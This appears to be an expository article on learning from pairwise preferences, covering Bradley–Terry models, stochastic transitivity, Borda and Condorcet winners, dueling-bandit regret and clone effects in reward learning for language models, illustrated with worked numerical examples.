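# Learning from pairwise comparisons when no single reward exists: Borda scores, confidence bounds and regret

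## What do pairwise comparisons tell a learner, and when is there no reward behind them?

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a branch of statistics and machine learning in which a program tries to find good options from judgements about which of two is better. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) traces the standard models to Thurstone in 1927 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Closely related methods now rank chess players and Xbox gamers, order search results, and turn people's judgements of chatbot answers into a training signal. Most of these applications assume that every option has a hidden numerical value, its reward, and that each comparison is a noisy indication of which option has the higher reward. Sometimes no such values exist, and one remedy is to give each option a Borda score, the probability that it beats a randomly drawn alternative.

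*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem with a set of contexts, a set of actions and a preference function. A context x is the situation in which a choice is made, and an action a is one of the options. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is a response. A policy assigns an action to every context. The preference function f(x, a, a') is the probability that action a wins a comparison with action a' in context x. With finitely many actions and no context, f reduces to a preference matrix, whose entry p(i, j) is the probability that action i wins against action j. The entries p(i, j) and p(j, i) add up to 1, and p(i, i) is 1/2 by convention. Action i "beats" action j if p(i, j) is above 1/2.

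The learner never sees these probabilities, only single wins and losses. Even an exact probability can have more than one explanation. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that if A is chosen over B 60% of the time, this could mean that every person picks A six times in ten, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. The learner can't tell these two populations apart if each answer comes from a new, anonymous person.

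The main reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that they are worse at giving scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each person to give numbers or compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure errors the same way for both groups. Direct comparison gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, though in the two without a right answer, "error" meant disagreement between people. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with scores, and the median time was 84 seconds against 305. For rating advertising taglines, the error rates were much closer, at 29% and 31%. Experts also agreed more when they compared. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*,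 Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same specialists judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways, and agreement between the rankings was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores, where 1 is full agreement. The drawbacks are that one comparison gives only one bit of information and that a ranking built from comparisons has no absolute scale.

### Link functions and the Bradley–Terry model

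To get from comparisons back to numbers, most methods assume that

f(x, a, a') = ρ(r(x, a) − r(x, a')),

where r is the unknown reward and ρ is the link function, an increasing function that turns a difference of rewards into a probability. It satisfies ρ(t) + ρ(−t) = 1, so equal rewards give a fair coin. If ρ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), this is the Bradley–Terry model. If ρ is the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, it is Thurstone's.

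If three actions have rewards 2, 1 and 0, then under Bradley–Terry the first beats the second with probability 0.73, the second beats the third with probability 0.73, and the first beats the third with probability 0.88. Adding 100 to all three rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on reward differences. A reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so odds multiply along a chain. If one action beats a second 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and the second beats a third 60% of the time (3 to 2), then the first must beat the third at odds of 27 to 2, or about 93% of the time. This prediction requires no comparison between the first and the third, so a learner using the model needs fewer comparisons, but the prediction can be wrong.

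The logistic shape can be derived from a model of how a person chooses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a version in which a person has a fixed utility for each response, adds an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution to each, and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution. This is a plausible model of one person whose answers vary, but standard practice applies it to a group of people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this treats conflicting answers from different annotators as noise around a shared truth.

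Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, its reward measures how reliably an action wins, which may differ from how much better the action is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two corrections about the same reward difference.

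### Two senses in which a reward can exist

The claim that "there is a reward behind these preferences" is ambiguous, and much depends on which version is true.

In the weak sense, comparisons have a reward behind them if each action can be given a number so that a has a higher number than b exactly when a beats b. These numbers show which action in a pair wins, but not how often. With finitely many actions and no exact ties, such numbers exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, which is a closed chain of actions in which each beats the next.

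In the strong sense, the numbers together with some link function reproduce the probabilities themselves. The strong sense implies the weak sense, but the converse fails, as a data set of snack choices shows. In the figures Si takes from an earlier experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These choices rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks third. But the reward gap between KitKat and fruit snacks would have to exceed the gap between KitKat and M&M's, so under any link function KitKat should beat fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, not 61%. Bradley–Terry would predict 88%.

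The snacks violate strong stochastic transitivity: if a is preferred to b and b to c, then a beats c with a probability at least as large as the larger of those two. Every model with a reward and a link function satisfies this requirement, but some preferences satisfy it and still fit no such model. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. The cars run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort falls in the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise makes a noisy choice based on comfort. Suppose car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8. Car 2 always beats car 4, because the difference is 12 kilometres per litre. In a model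 with rewards, the first two probabilities would require r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4), and therefore r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4). Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1, so no rewards and link function fit these preferences.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states an exact test for Bradley–Terry as a cycle criterion. A Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds of the comparisons sum to zero around every closed loop of actions.

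A failure of the strong sense matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who only wants the top action can tolerate wrong probabilities as long as the order is right. But a fit that assumes the wrong probabilities may also get the order wrong. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that the Elo rating, a chess rating closely related to Bradley–Terry, can do so in some simple games that have a true order.

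### How a reward goes missing

Pooling people who disagree is probably the most familiar cause. Suppose a third of the population ranks three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Each person is consistent, yet across the population A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's paradox. Dong and colleagues calculate that the log-odds of these three probabilities sum to 3 log 2, about 2.1, whereas under a Bradley–Terry reward they would sum to zero.

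Milder disagreement can leave the order intact but make the probabilities inconsistent with a single reward. The snack figures are reproduced exactly if 58% of people rank KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% fruit, KitKat, M&M's; 16% fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% KitKat, fruit, M&M's. Nobody in that population wavers or finds any comparison difficult. Si tested this kind of explanation on the snack data and on a second experiment about image similarity, and in both it did better than the explanation that some pairs are harder to compare.

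A single judge can also produce a cycle by weighing several criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) applies this observation, which May made in 1954, to a robot judged on position, speed and stability. The better of two behaviours is the one that is ahead on at least two of the three criteria. Suppose behaviour A ranks first on position, second on speed and last on stability, B ranks second, last and first, and C ranks last, first and second. Then A beats B on position and speed, B beats C on position and stability, and C beats A on speed and stability. Formally, this is Condorcet's paradox again, with criteria in place of voters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for cycles in judgements of language-model answers, where different attributes dominate different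 comparisons. In the example of the four cars, using two criteria made the probabilities inconsistent but still left a consistent ranking.

Comparisons can also be intransitive in contests, where nobody's taste is involved, because an opponent may have a strength that matters only against certain others. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such "counter relationships" in trading-card games and team shooters, where a player with a lower rating consistently beats one particular player with a higher rating. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) mentions basketball teams, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity in records of human chess and among Go programs. These examples show only that full cycles can occur in preference data, not how often they do.

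### A running example

In an example with three actions, a beats b with probability 0.9, b beats c with probability 0.6, and c beats a with probability 0.6. Each entry below is the probability that the row action beats the column action.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

No rewards for a, b and c can match these preferences. Since a beats b, r(a) must exceed r(b), and since b beats c, r(b) must exceed r(c). So r(a) must exceed r(c), but c beats a, which requires the opposite. This argument doesn't depend on the link function, so a different one would not help, and neither would a larger neural network for r or more data. So no reward exists in the weak sense, and therefore none exists in the strong sense. In log-odds, the loop adds up to 2.20 + 0.41 + 0.41, about 3.0. From the first two probabilities, Bradley–Terry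 would have predicted that a beats c about 93% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

Disagreement between consistent people is not enough to explain this matrix. At most two of the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" can hold in any single ranking, so in a population of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1. The same limit applies to people whose choices vary according to a Bradley–Terry model, because each choice follows a randomly drawn ranking. At least a tenth of the judgements must therefore come from circular preferences, such as those produced by a two-out-of-three rule. A tenth is also enough. If 40% of judges rank a > b > c, 40% rank c > a > b, 10% rank b > c > a, and the last 10% always prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the mixture gives exactly the table above.

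### Dueling bandits and regret

So far we have treated the matrix as known, but a learner has to discover it. The standard model of this task is the dueling bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which is why the literature calls actions "arms". *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the protocol. In each round, the learner uses the results of earlier rounds to pick two actions, i and j. It then sees only which one wins, not a score or a margin of victory. Action i wins with probability p(i, j), and otherwise j wins, independently of all previous rounds. In the version by Mehta and colleagues, the learner also chooses the context in which to compare the actions.

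Regret measures how much worse the learner does than if it had known the best action from the start. Simple regret, one of its two forms, measures only how far the learner's final policy falls short of the best policy. This suits a company that pays annotators for a month and then releases a model, since bad answers shown to the annotators harm nobody. Mehta and colleagues use a stricter version, which measures the shortfall in the worst context rather than the average across contexts.

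Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall over all rounds of learning. It suits a search engine that experiments on its own users, because they have to live with every poor result. In the common definition that Busa-Fekete and colleagues give, the regret of an action is the probability that the best action wins against it, minus one half, and the regret of a round is the average over the two actions compared. If the best action wins against one of them with probability 0.9 and against the other with probability 0.6, the round's regret is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. When the best action beats all the others, a round has zero regret only if the learner compares that action with itself, which produces a random result and no information.

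Both forms assume there is a best action. In the running example, if we call a the best and apply the common definition, a learner that plays c against itself in every round has a regret of −0.1 per round, so it keeps doing better than the supposed optimum. Calling b or c the best leads to the same problem, because a beats b and b beats c. Defining regret on this matrix therefore requires some other score that ranks one of the three actions first.

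## What does a Borda score measure?

The Borda score of an action is the probability that it wins a comparison with a randomly drawn opponent. Since each action gets a single number, the scores rank the actions even when the pairwise results form a Condorcet cycle. In the running example, a beats b with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.4, and it meets each half the time, so its score is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. The scores of c and b are (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.50 and (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35. Action a ranks first even though it loses to c more often than it wins, because its large margin over b outweighs its small deficit against c. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) points out that every preference matrix has a Borda winner, an action with the highest score, though two actions may tie.

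### Two conventions for a finite set

The calculation above leaves out the comparison of an action with itself. With K actions, it is

B'(i) = (1/(K−1)) · Σ p(i, j), summed over all j other than i.

Other work includes the self-comparison, p(i, i) = 1/2, and divides by K:

B(i) = (1/K) · Σ p(i, j), summed over all j.

Wu and colleagues mention the first version and then use the second. The two give the same ranking because B(i) = ((K−1)·B'(i) + 1/2)/K, which shrinks every score by the same factor and adds the same constant. In the running example, the scores of a, c and b change from 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35 to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The gaps shrink to (K−1)/K of their original size, which is two thirds here. With a thousand actions, the change is negligible.

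Under both conventions the scores average exactly 1/2, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. A Borda score is therefore relative to the other actions in the set. An action that scores 0.5 may be mediocre in a mixed set or one of many equally excellent actions, and its score can fall if stronger actions join the set.

### From counting ranks to a win probability

The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who presented a new voting rule to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770 and published it in 1784. He objected to the ordinary election, in which each voter names one candidate. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda imagines 21 voters and three candidates. One voter ranks them A > B > C, seven rank them A > C > B, seven B > C > A, and six C > B > A. Candidate A wins the ordinary election with eight votes to B's seven and C's six, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last.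 Borda compares B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third.

His remedy is to give a candidate one point for each last place, two for each second place and three for each first place. The totals are 37 for A, 42 for B and 47 for C, so C wins. Borda then considers holding a separate election for each pair of candidates and adding up each candidate's votes. This gives 16, 21 and 26, each 21 lower than before, and he proves that the two methods always agree. A voter who ranks a candidate first of three prefers it to both others, and so gives it two votes in the pairwise elections. A second place gives one vote and a last place none. A candidate's rank points therefore equal its pairwise votes plus one point per voter. Borda preferred ranked ballots because many candidates would require too many separate elections (quoted in Barnett, *The French Connection*).

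Each candidate takes part in two of these elections, with 21 votes in each, so we divide its pairwise total by 42. This gives 0.38 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.62 for C. If p(i, j) is the share of voters who prefer i to j, these are the candidates' Borda scores. C's score, for example, is the probability that a random voter prefers C to a random other candidate.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that if each person has a fixed utility for every option, an option's Borda score is also its percentile among the alternatives, averaged over people. An option that everyone places above 80% of the alternatives scores 0.8, whether it is slightly or vastly better than those alternatives. Borda defended the equal steps between ranks by arguing that a ballot gives no reason to place the second candidate closer to the first than to the third. Equal steps are a reasonable default when only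 rankings are available, but they are still an assumption about how much people care.

### The Borda function on larger spaces

Averaging over a list stops working when the actions form a continuum, such as all temperatures and pressures at which a laboratory could make a material. *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits* (Xu, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Borda function for this case. The paper's learner looks for the maximum of an unknown function and can either measure the function at a point or compare two points, which takes fewer resources. The Borda function of a point is the probability that it wins against a point drawn uniformly from the whole space. The two conventions for a finite set then coincide, because the probability of drawing the point itself from a continuum is zero.

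Xu and colleagues had three reasons for this indirect approach. Under a link function, there is no closed formula for updating beliefs about the hidden function after a comparison. The function behind the comparisons may also differ from the one measured directly, for instance if specialists make the comparisons and the measurements come from experiments. Finally, people's comparisons can be circular. The Borda function avoids the first problem because the learner can estimate it directly, by comparing a point with random opponents and recording how often the point wins. Xu and colleagues credit Ailon and colleagues (2014) with using random opponents earlier, in a method that worked only with a linear link function.

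The Borda function was originally used to find the maximum of another function. Xu and colleagues assume that the Borda function peaks at the same point as the function behind the comparisons. They don't require each comparison to be consistent with that function, so their assumption allows some circularity.

Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, added contexts. Their contextual Borda function is

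f_r(x, a) = the average of f(x, a, a') over actions a' drawn uniformly from the action space.

The Borda score measures how often action a beats other actions in the same context x, so scores from different contexts are not comparable. If all the answers to one question are excellent and all the answers to another are useless, the average score is still 1/2 for both questions.

Nothing requires the opponents to be uniform. For any opponent distribution μ, which may depend on the context, the general definition is

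B_μ(x, a) = the average of f(x, a, a') over actions a' drawn from μ.

With finitely many actions and no context, this is the weighted sum Σ μ(j)·p(i, j), the form that *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses. Halpern and colleagues take μ to be whatever distribution supplies the responses for comparison, and they count a tie as half a win. All the earlier definitions are special cases, except that the version with K−1 excludes comparing an action with itself. When the weights are unequal, this can change the ranking, because each action is then compared against a different distribution. The calculations below therefore allow self-comparison.

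### The Borda reduction

To estimate a's score in the running example, the learner could estimate a's chances of beating b and c separately and average them. A simpler method is to choose the opponent by tossing a fair coin, run one comparison, and record 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The probability of recording 1 is ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.65, which is a's Borda score. If the learner draws a new opponent each time, the records behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65.

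Jamieson and colleagues call this the Borda reduction. It turns a dueling bandit into an ordinary multi-armed bandit, in which the learner picks one action per round and sees a noisy reward for it. Methods for ordinary bandits then apply without change, and the learner estimates K scores instead of K(K−1)/2 pairwise probabilities. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier researchers considered merely identifying the Borda winner trivial because of this reduction.

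The reduction requires the learner to control how opponents are drawn. In a record of past comparisons in which a met c nine times out of ten, a's raw win rate would be about 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.45, below its uniform score of 0.65. The learner can correct for this by estimating a's win rate against each opponent and averaging these rates equally, but only if the record contains enough comparisons with every opponent. When a chosen action faces a random opponent, the result is a fair sample of the chosen action's score but not of the opponent's, because the opponent did not face a random action.

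### The opponent distribution is a value choice

Suppose that the opponent is a with probability μ(a), b with probability μ(b) and c with probability μ(c). In the running example, a does 0.5 better than c against b (0.9 against 0.4), 0.1 worse against a (0.5 against 0.6), and 0.1 worse against c (0.4 against 0.5). The difference between their scores is therefore

B_μ(a) − B_μ(c) = 0.5·μ(b) − 0.1·(1 − μ(b)) = 0.6·μ(b) − 0.1.

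So a outscores c only if b makes up more than one sixth of the opponents. Under the uniform distribution b makes up a third, and a wins comfortably. If b is rare, beating b adds little to a's score, and c comes out ahead. If c makes up enough of the opponents, b can have the highest score.

| Weights on a, b, c | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.500 | a |
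| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.365 | 0.535 | c |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.460 | 0.540 | 0.500 | b |

The preference matrix is the same in all three rows, so more comparisons can't show which row is correct. Choosing an opponent distribution means deciding which opponents matter and how much, which is a value choice even if nobody makes it deliberately.

The choice of opponent distribution does not always change the ranking. If one action does better than another against every possible opponent, it has the higher score under every distribution. When preferences follow a reward and a strictly increasing link function, an action with a higher reward does better against every opponent, so the distribution can change the sizes of the scores but not their order. Without such a reward, the distribution can change which action has the highest score.

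A uniform distribution over opponents is also a choice. On a continuous space, it depends on the scale of measurement. If an action is a concentration between 1 and 100 milligrams per litre, a uniform draw in milligrams picks an opponent above 10 about 91% of the time, while a uniform draw on a logarithmic scale picks one half the time. The two draws can produce different Borda winners. On a finite set, a uniform distribution depends on what counts as a separate action.

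### Near-duplicate options

Suppose the actions are answers to a question, the list contains nine phrasings of a, two of b and nine of c, and people have no preference between phrasings of the same answer. Drawing uniformly from these 20 entries gives a, b and c weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, so c wins. If each answer appeared once, a would win, even though people's preferences between the answers are the same in both cases.

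Copying an answer can even lower its rank. If the list contains five copies of a and one each of b and c, a scores 0.543 and c scores 0.557, because each extra copy of a is another opponent that c beats. For the same reason, b wins if the list contains five copies of c and one each of a and b.

A slightly worse copy of a candidate can instead help the original win. If a fourth candidate, B2, joins Borda's election and every voter ranks B2 immediately below B, the pairwise vote totals are 42 for B, 39 for C, 24 for A and 21 for B2. B overtakes C because all 21 voters prefer B to B2, even though 13 of them still prefer C to B. Borda had complained that similar candidates split the vote under the ordinary rule, but under his own rule a party can help its favourite by nominating a similar, weaker candidate.

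Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, calls the property that the Borda rule lacks "independence of clones". Tideman introduced it in 1987, as Delemazure (2026) recounts in *Independence of Approximate Clones*. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them does not change the outcome, except that the remaining clone may replace the removed one as winner.

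Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, applied the idea to reward learning for language models. Exact copies of a response are easy to remove but paraphrases are not, so they require that adding a response very close to an existing one should barely change any of the learned rewards. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with the usual penalty on large rewards, fails this requirement. It fails because, when the data cover every pair equally, a fit that can give each response its own reward ranks the responses by their average win rates, which are their Borda scores.

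Procaccia and colleagues ran an experiment with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained a neural network on the original comparisons and then on a data set with additional near-copies. Romance had the highest average reward with the original data, and art had the highest with the near-copies added. Both data sets were fairly large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers built the example to show the problem, and they say it does not indicate how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

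Their solution gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. In one example, the responses are three corners of a unit square, with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added next to the last corner, that corner's weight drops to 0.025 and the new response gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the original 0.375, and the other two weights fall only slightly. Fitting Bradley–Terry with these weights ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, which is a Borda score with the weights as the opponent distribution. With these weights, the average rewards of the three topics in the Paris experiment stayed roughly the same when the clones were added.

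So the repair changes the opponent distribution, but the designer still has to choose one. Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee depends on the numerical representation of the responses, the distance measure and the space over which the weights are calculated. The designer no longer has to find duplicates but has to specify which responses count as close. For example, two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close in one representation and far apart in another.

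Replacing Borda scores does not fully solve the problem either. Delemazure studied three voting rules that are independent of exact clones and proved that, with four or more candidates, all three can fail for approximate clones, however close. But in Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and small-group deliberations, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner. A maximal lottery is another alternative. It is a probability mixture of actions that no single action beats more than half the time. Exact copies don't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues warn that arbitrarily close approximate copies still can. This need not happen often. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added up to 1,000 slightly varied copies of prompts on which one Gemini model did badly. The copies increasingly skewed the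 Elo ratings, while ratings based on a related game-theoretic equilibrium changed only gradually.

Clones can also help their owner through noise in the estimated scores, regardless of the opponent distribution. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study websites that rank language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. They assume that the votes follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so there is one true ranking. Even then, a company that submits the same model twice gets two noisy estimates of its quality, and the higher one may reach the top of the table. This benefit disappears with unlimited votes, whereas the clone effects in the running example remain even if the learner knows every probability exactly. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a different remedy, in which each company ranks its own models, and whenever the estimated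 scores contradict this ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest of their scores. They prove that the possible gain from cloning then shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair.

### A fixed pool of opponents

A defender of Borda scores can reply that dependence on the opponents is a fault only if the opponents are arbitrary. The clone effects above arise because the candidates and the opponents are the same list. If the designer fixes a separate pool of opponents in advance, adding a copy of c to the candidates leaves the existing scores unchanged, and the copy gets the same score as c.

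The pool can also represent real competitors. A company whose customers choose between its product and existing rivals could draw each rival in proportion to its market share. If the rivals are a, b and c, with shares of 45%, 10% and 45%, a version of the product that performs like c is the best choice for winning customers, and choosing by the uniform score would give the wrong answer. The score should depend on the weights here, just as an average exam score should depend on which questions the examiners set.

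This reply is convincing when someone can explain why the pool is composed as it is. It is weaker when the pool is whatever responses a language model happened to generate, since, as Halpern and colleagues note, the number of variants of an answer reflects the sampling and filtering process as much as human preference. The pool must also contain strong opponents. Mehta and colleagues argue for this reason against drawing opponents uniformly when the actions are texts. Almost every random string of tokens is gibberish, so nearly any readable answer would win nearly every comparison and score close to 1.

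## When does a Condorcet winner exist, and when is it also the Borda winner?

A Condorcet winner has to beat every other action separately, so unlike a Borda score, it does not depend on the choice of opponents, but it may not exist. It exists exactly when some row of the preference matrix has every entry above 1/2, apart from the 1/2 on the diagonal. No matrix has two such rows, since each of the two actions would have to beat the other. In the running example, every row contains an entry below 1/2 (0.4 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c), so there is no Condorcet winner.

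An action with a Borda score of 1/2 or less can't be the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats each opponent with probability above 1/2, so its average over uniform opponents is also above 1/2. Including the self-comparison adds one term of exactly 1/2, which still leaves the average above 1/2. The same argument works for any opponent distribution that doesn't put all its weight on the winner itself. The test can't confirm a Condorcet winner, because an action can score well above 1/2 and still lose to another action. In the running example, only action a scores above 1/2, and it loses to c, so there is no Condorcet winner.

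### Conditions that guarantee a winner

A Condorcet winner exists if there are no exact ties and no Condorcet cycle. Suppose we start at any action and keep moving to one that beats the current action. Without a cycle, this walk never returns to an action it has left. Since there are finitely many actions, it must stop, and it can only stop at a Condorcet winner. Removing the winner and repeating the walk gives second place, then third, and so on down to a full ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the resulting equivalence between having no cycle and having a reward in the weak sense.

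They also show that a search for cycles only has to look at triples. In a cycle of more than three actions, the first action either loses to the third or beats it. If it loses, the first three actions form a cycle. If it wins, removing the second action leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the step eventually gives a cycle of three. With ten actions, there are 120 triples to check.

A closely related condition, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if i wins at least half the time against j, and j at least half the time against k, then i wins at least half the time against k. Without ties, this is the same as having no cycle, but with ties it can fail even when there is no cycle. This happens when c beats a, a beats b, and b and c tie. There is also no Condorcet winner in this case, because c does not beat b.

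Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the sizes of the probabilities, and a link function restricts them further. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that a general matrix has K(K−1)/2 free entries, while a Bradley–Terry model has only K−1 free parameters. For ten actions, nine Bradley–Terry parameters determine all 45 probabilities. In the table, each condition implies the ones below it, and each example fails the condition above it.

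| Condition | Example | Is the Condorcet winner also the Borda winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct rewards and a strictly increasing link function | Any Bradley–Terry model with distinct rewards | Always |
| Strong stochastic transitivity, no ties | The four cars | Always |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, no ties | The three snacks | Not always |
| Some action beats all others | The running example with d added | Not always |

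For a link function to give a Condorcet winner, only the best reward has to be unique, and ties further down do no harm.

To explain the last row, suppose we add to the running example an action d that beats a, b and c with probability 0.6 each. The cycle among a, b and c remains, so no reward exists even in the weak sense, but d is a Condorcet winner. A cycle rules out a Condorcet winner only if no action outside it beats every action in it. Here d also has the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for a. If d beat the others with probability 0.55 instead, it would still be the Condorcet winner, but a would have a higher Borda score, 0.58 against 0.55 for d.

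### Strong transitivity makes the two orders agree

Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, give a short proof that under strong stochastic transitivity a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score. One more case extends it to the whole ranking. Suppose i beats j. Then i does at least as well as j against every opponent k:

- If k is i or j itself, i does strictly better, because p(i, j) is above 1/2 and p(j, i) is below it.
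- If j wins at least half the time against k, strong transitivity applied to i, j and k gives p(i, k) ≥ p(j, k).
- If k beats j but does not beat i, then p(i, k) is at least 1/2 and p(j, k) is below it.
- If k beats both, then k beats i and i beats j, so k beats j at least as often as it beats i. Again p(i, k) ≥ p(j, k).

So every entry in i's row is at least as large as the entry in the same column of j's row, and two entries are strictly larger. When opponents are drawn uniformly, i therefore has the higher Borda score, and the Borda order matches the full preference order. This does not require a reward in the strong sense, since Borda scores correctly rank the four cars even though they fit no link function.

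Without ties, the converse also holds, so the Borda order is the same for every distribution of opponents exactly when strong stochastic transitivity holds. Suppose strong transitivity fails for some i, j and k, where i beats j and j beats k. Then i beats k less often than j does, or less often than i beats j. In the first case, j does better than i against k. In the second, k does better than j against i. Either way, a distribution concentrated on that opponent ranks the losing action of the pair above the winning one.

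Without it, Borda scores can rank the options differently from the pairwise choices. The snack choices rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks third, but the uniform Borda scores are 0.725 for KitKat, 0.405 for fruit snacks and 0.370 for M&M's. KitKat wins by both criteria, while M&M's fall below fruit snacks because they lose so heavily to KitKat.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues list a relaxed version of strong transitivity that measures how far preferences are from satisfying it. The margin of i over j is p(i, j) − 1/2. In the relaxed version, the first action's margin over the third can be up to γ times smaller than strong transitivity requires. KitKat's margin is 0.11 over fruit snacks and 0.34 over M&M's, so γ has to be about 3.

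### When the two winners differ

Jamieson and colleagues give an extreme case. Option c beats every other option with probability 0.51. Option b beats c with probability 0.49 and always beats the rest. With ten options, c is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.51, while b scores (8 + 0.49)/9, about 0.94. Weak transitivity holds if the other eight options have a consistent order. Strong transitivity fails badly, because it would require c to always beat those eight, given that c beats b and b always beats them. The factor γ would have to be 50.

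These numbers arise if 51% of people rank c first, b second and the other eight in a fixed order below, while 49% rank b first, then the other eight in the same order, and c last. The Condorcet winner, c, then comes fifth out of ten by Borda score.

Jamieson and colleagues argue that b should win, for instance if the options are T-shirt designs that users compare in pairs. Option c beats every other option only narrowly, and b loses only to c, also narrowly. In the population above, everyone ranks b first or second, and almost half rank c last. Jamieson and colleagues add that b is the safer choice when the probabilities are estimates. If a survey asks 100 new people about each pair, c has only about a 54% chance of winning any given contest outright and about a 0.4% chance of winning all nine. The survey would almost never identify c as the Condorcet winner, but it would show a clear Borda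 lead for b.

The argument for c is that a majority would vote to replace b with it, whatever the other options are. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) concludes that there is good reason to insist on choosing the Condorcet winner where one exists. Adding options that the Condorcet winner beats can't change the result, so it is immune to most of the clone effects that trouble Borda scores. In Borda's election, adding the extra candidate B2 made B the Borda winner, but C remained the Condorcet winner. An exact copy of the Condorcet winner is an exception, because the two copies tie and neither beats every other option.

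The Borda winner is a more convincing choice in the T-shirt example than in Borda's election, where it isn't convincing, because its lead over the T-shirts depends less on which opponents are included. Among the ten T-shirts, c does 0.01 better than b when the opponent is b or c, and b does 0.49 better than c when the opponent is any of the other eight. So c outscores b only if those eight make up less than 2% of the opponents, and almost any reasonable pool favours b. In Borda's election, B's lead comes entirely from its victories over B2, a candidate that nobody prefers to B.

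Even for the T-shirts, the answer depends on why the figure is 0.51. If people can't judge c at all and pick almost at random, c's narrow victories matter little.

### How often is there no winner?

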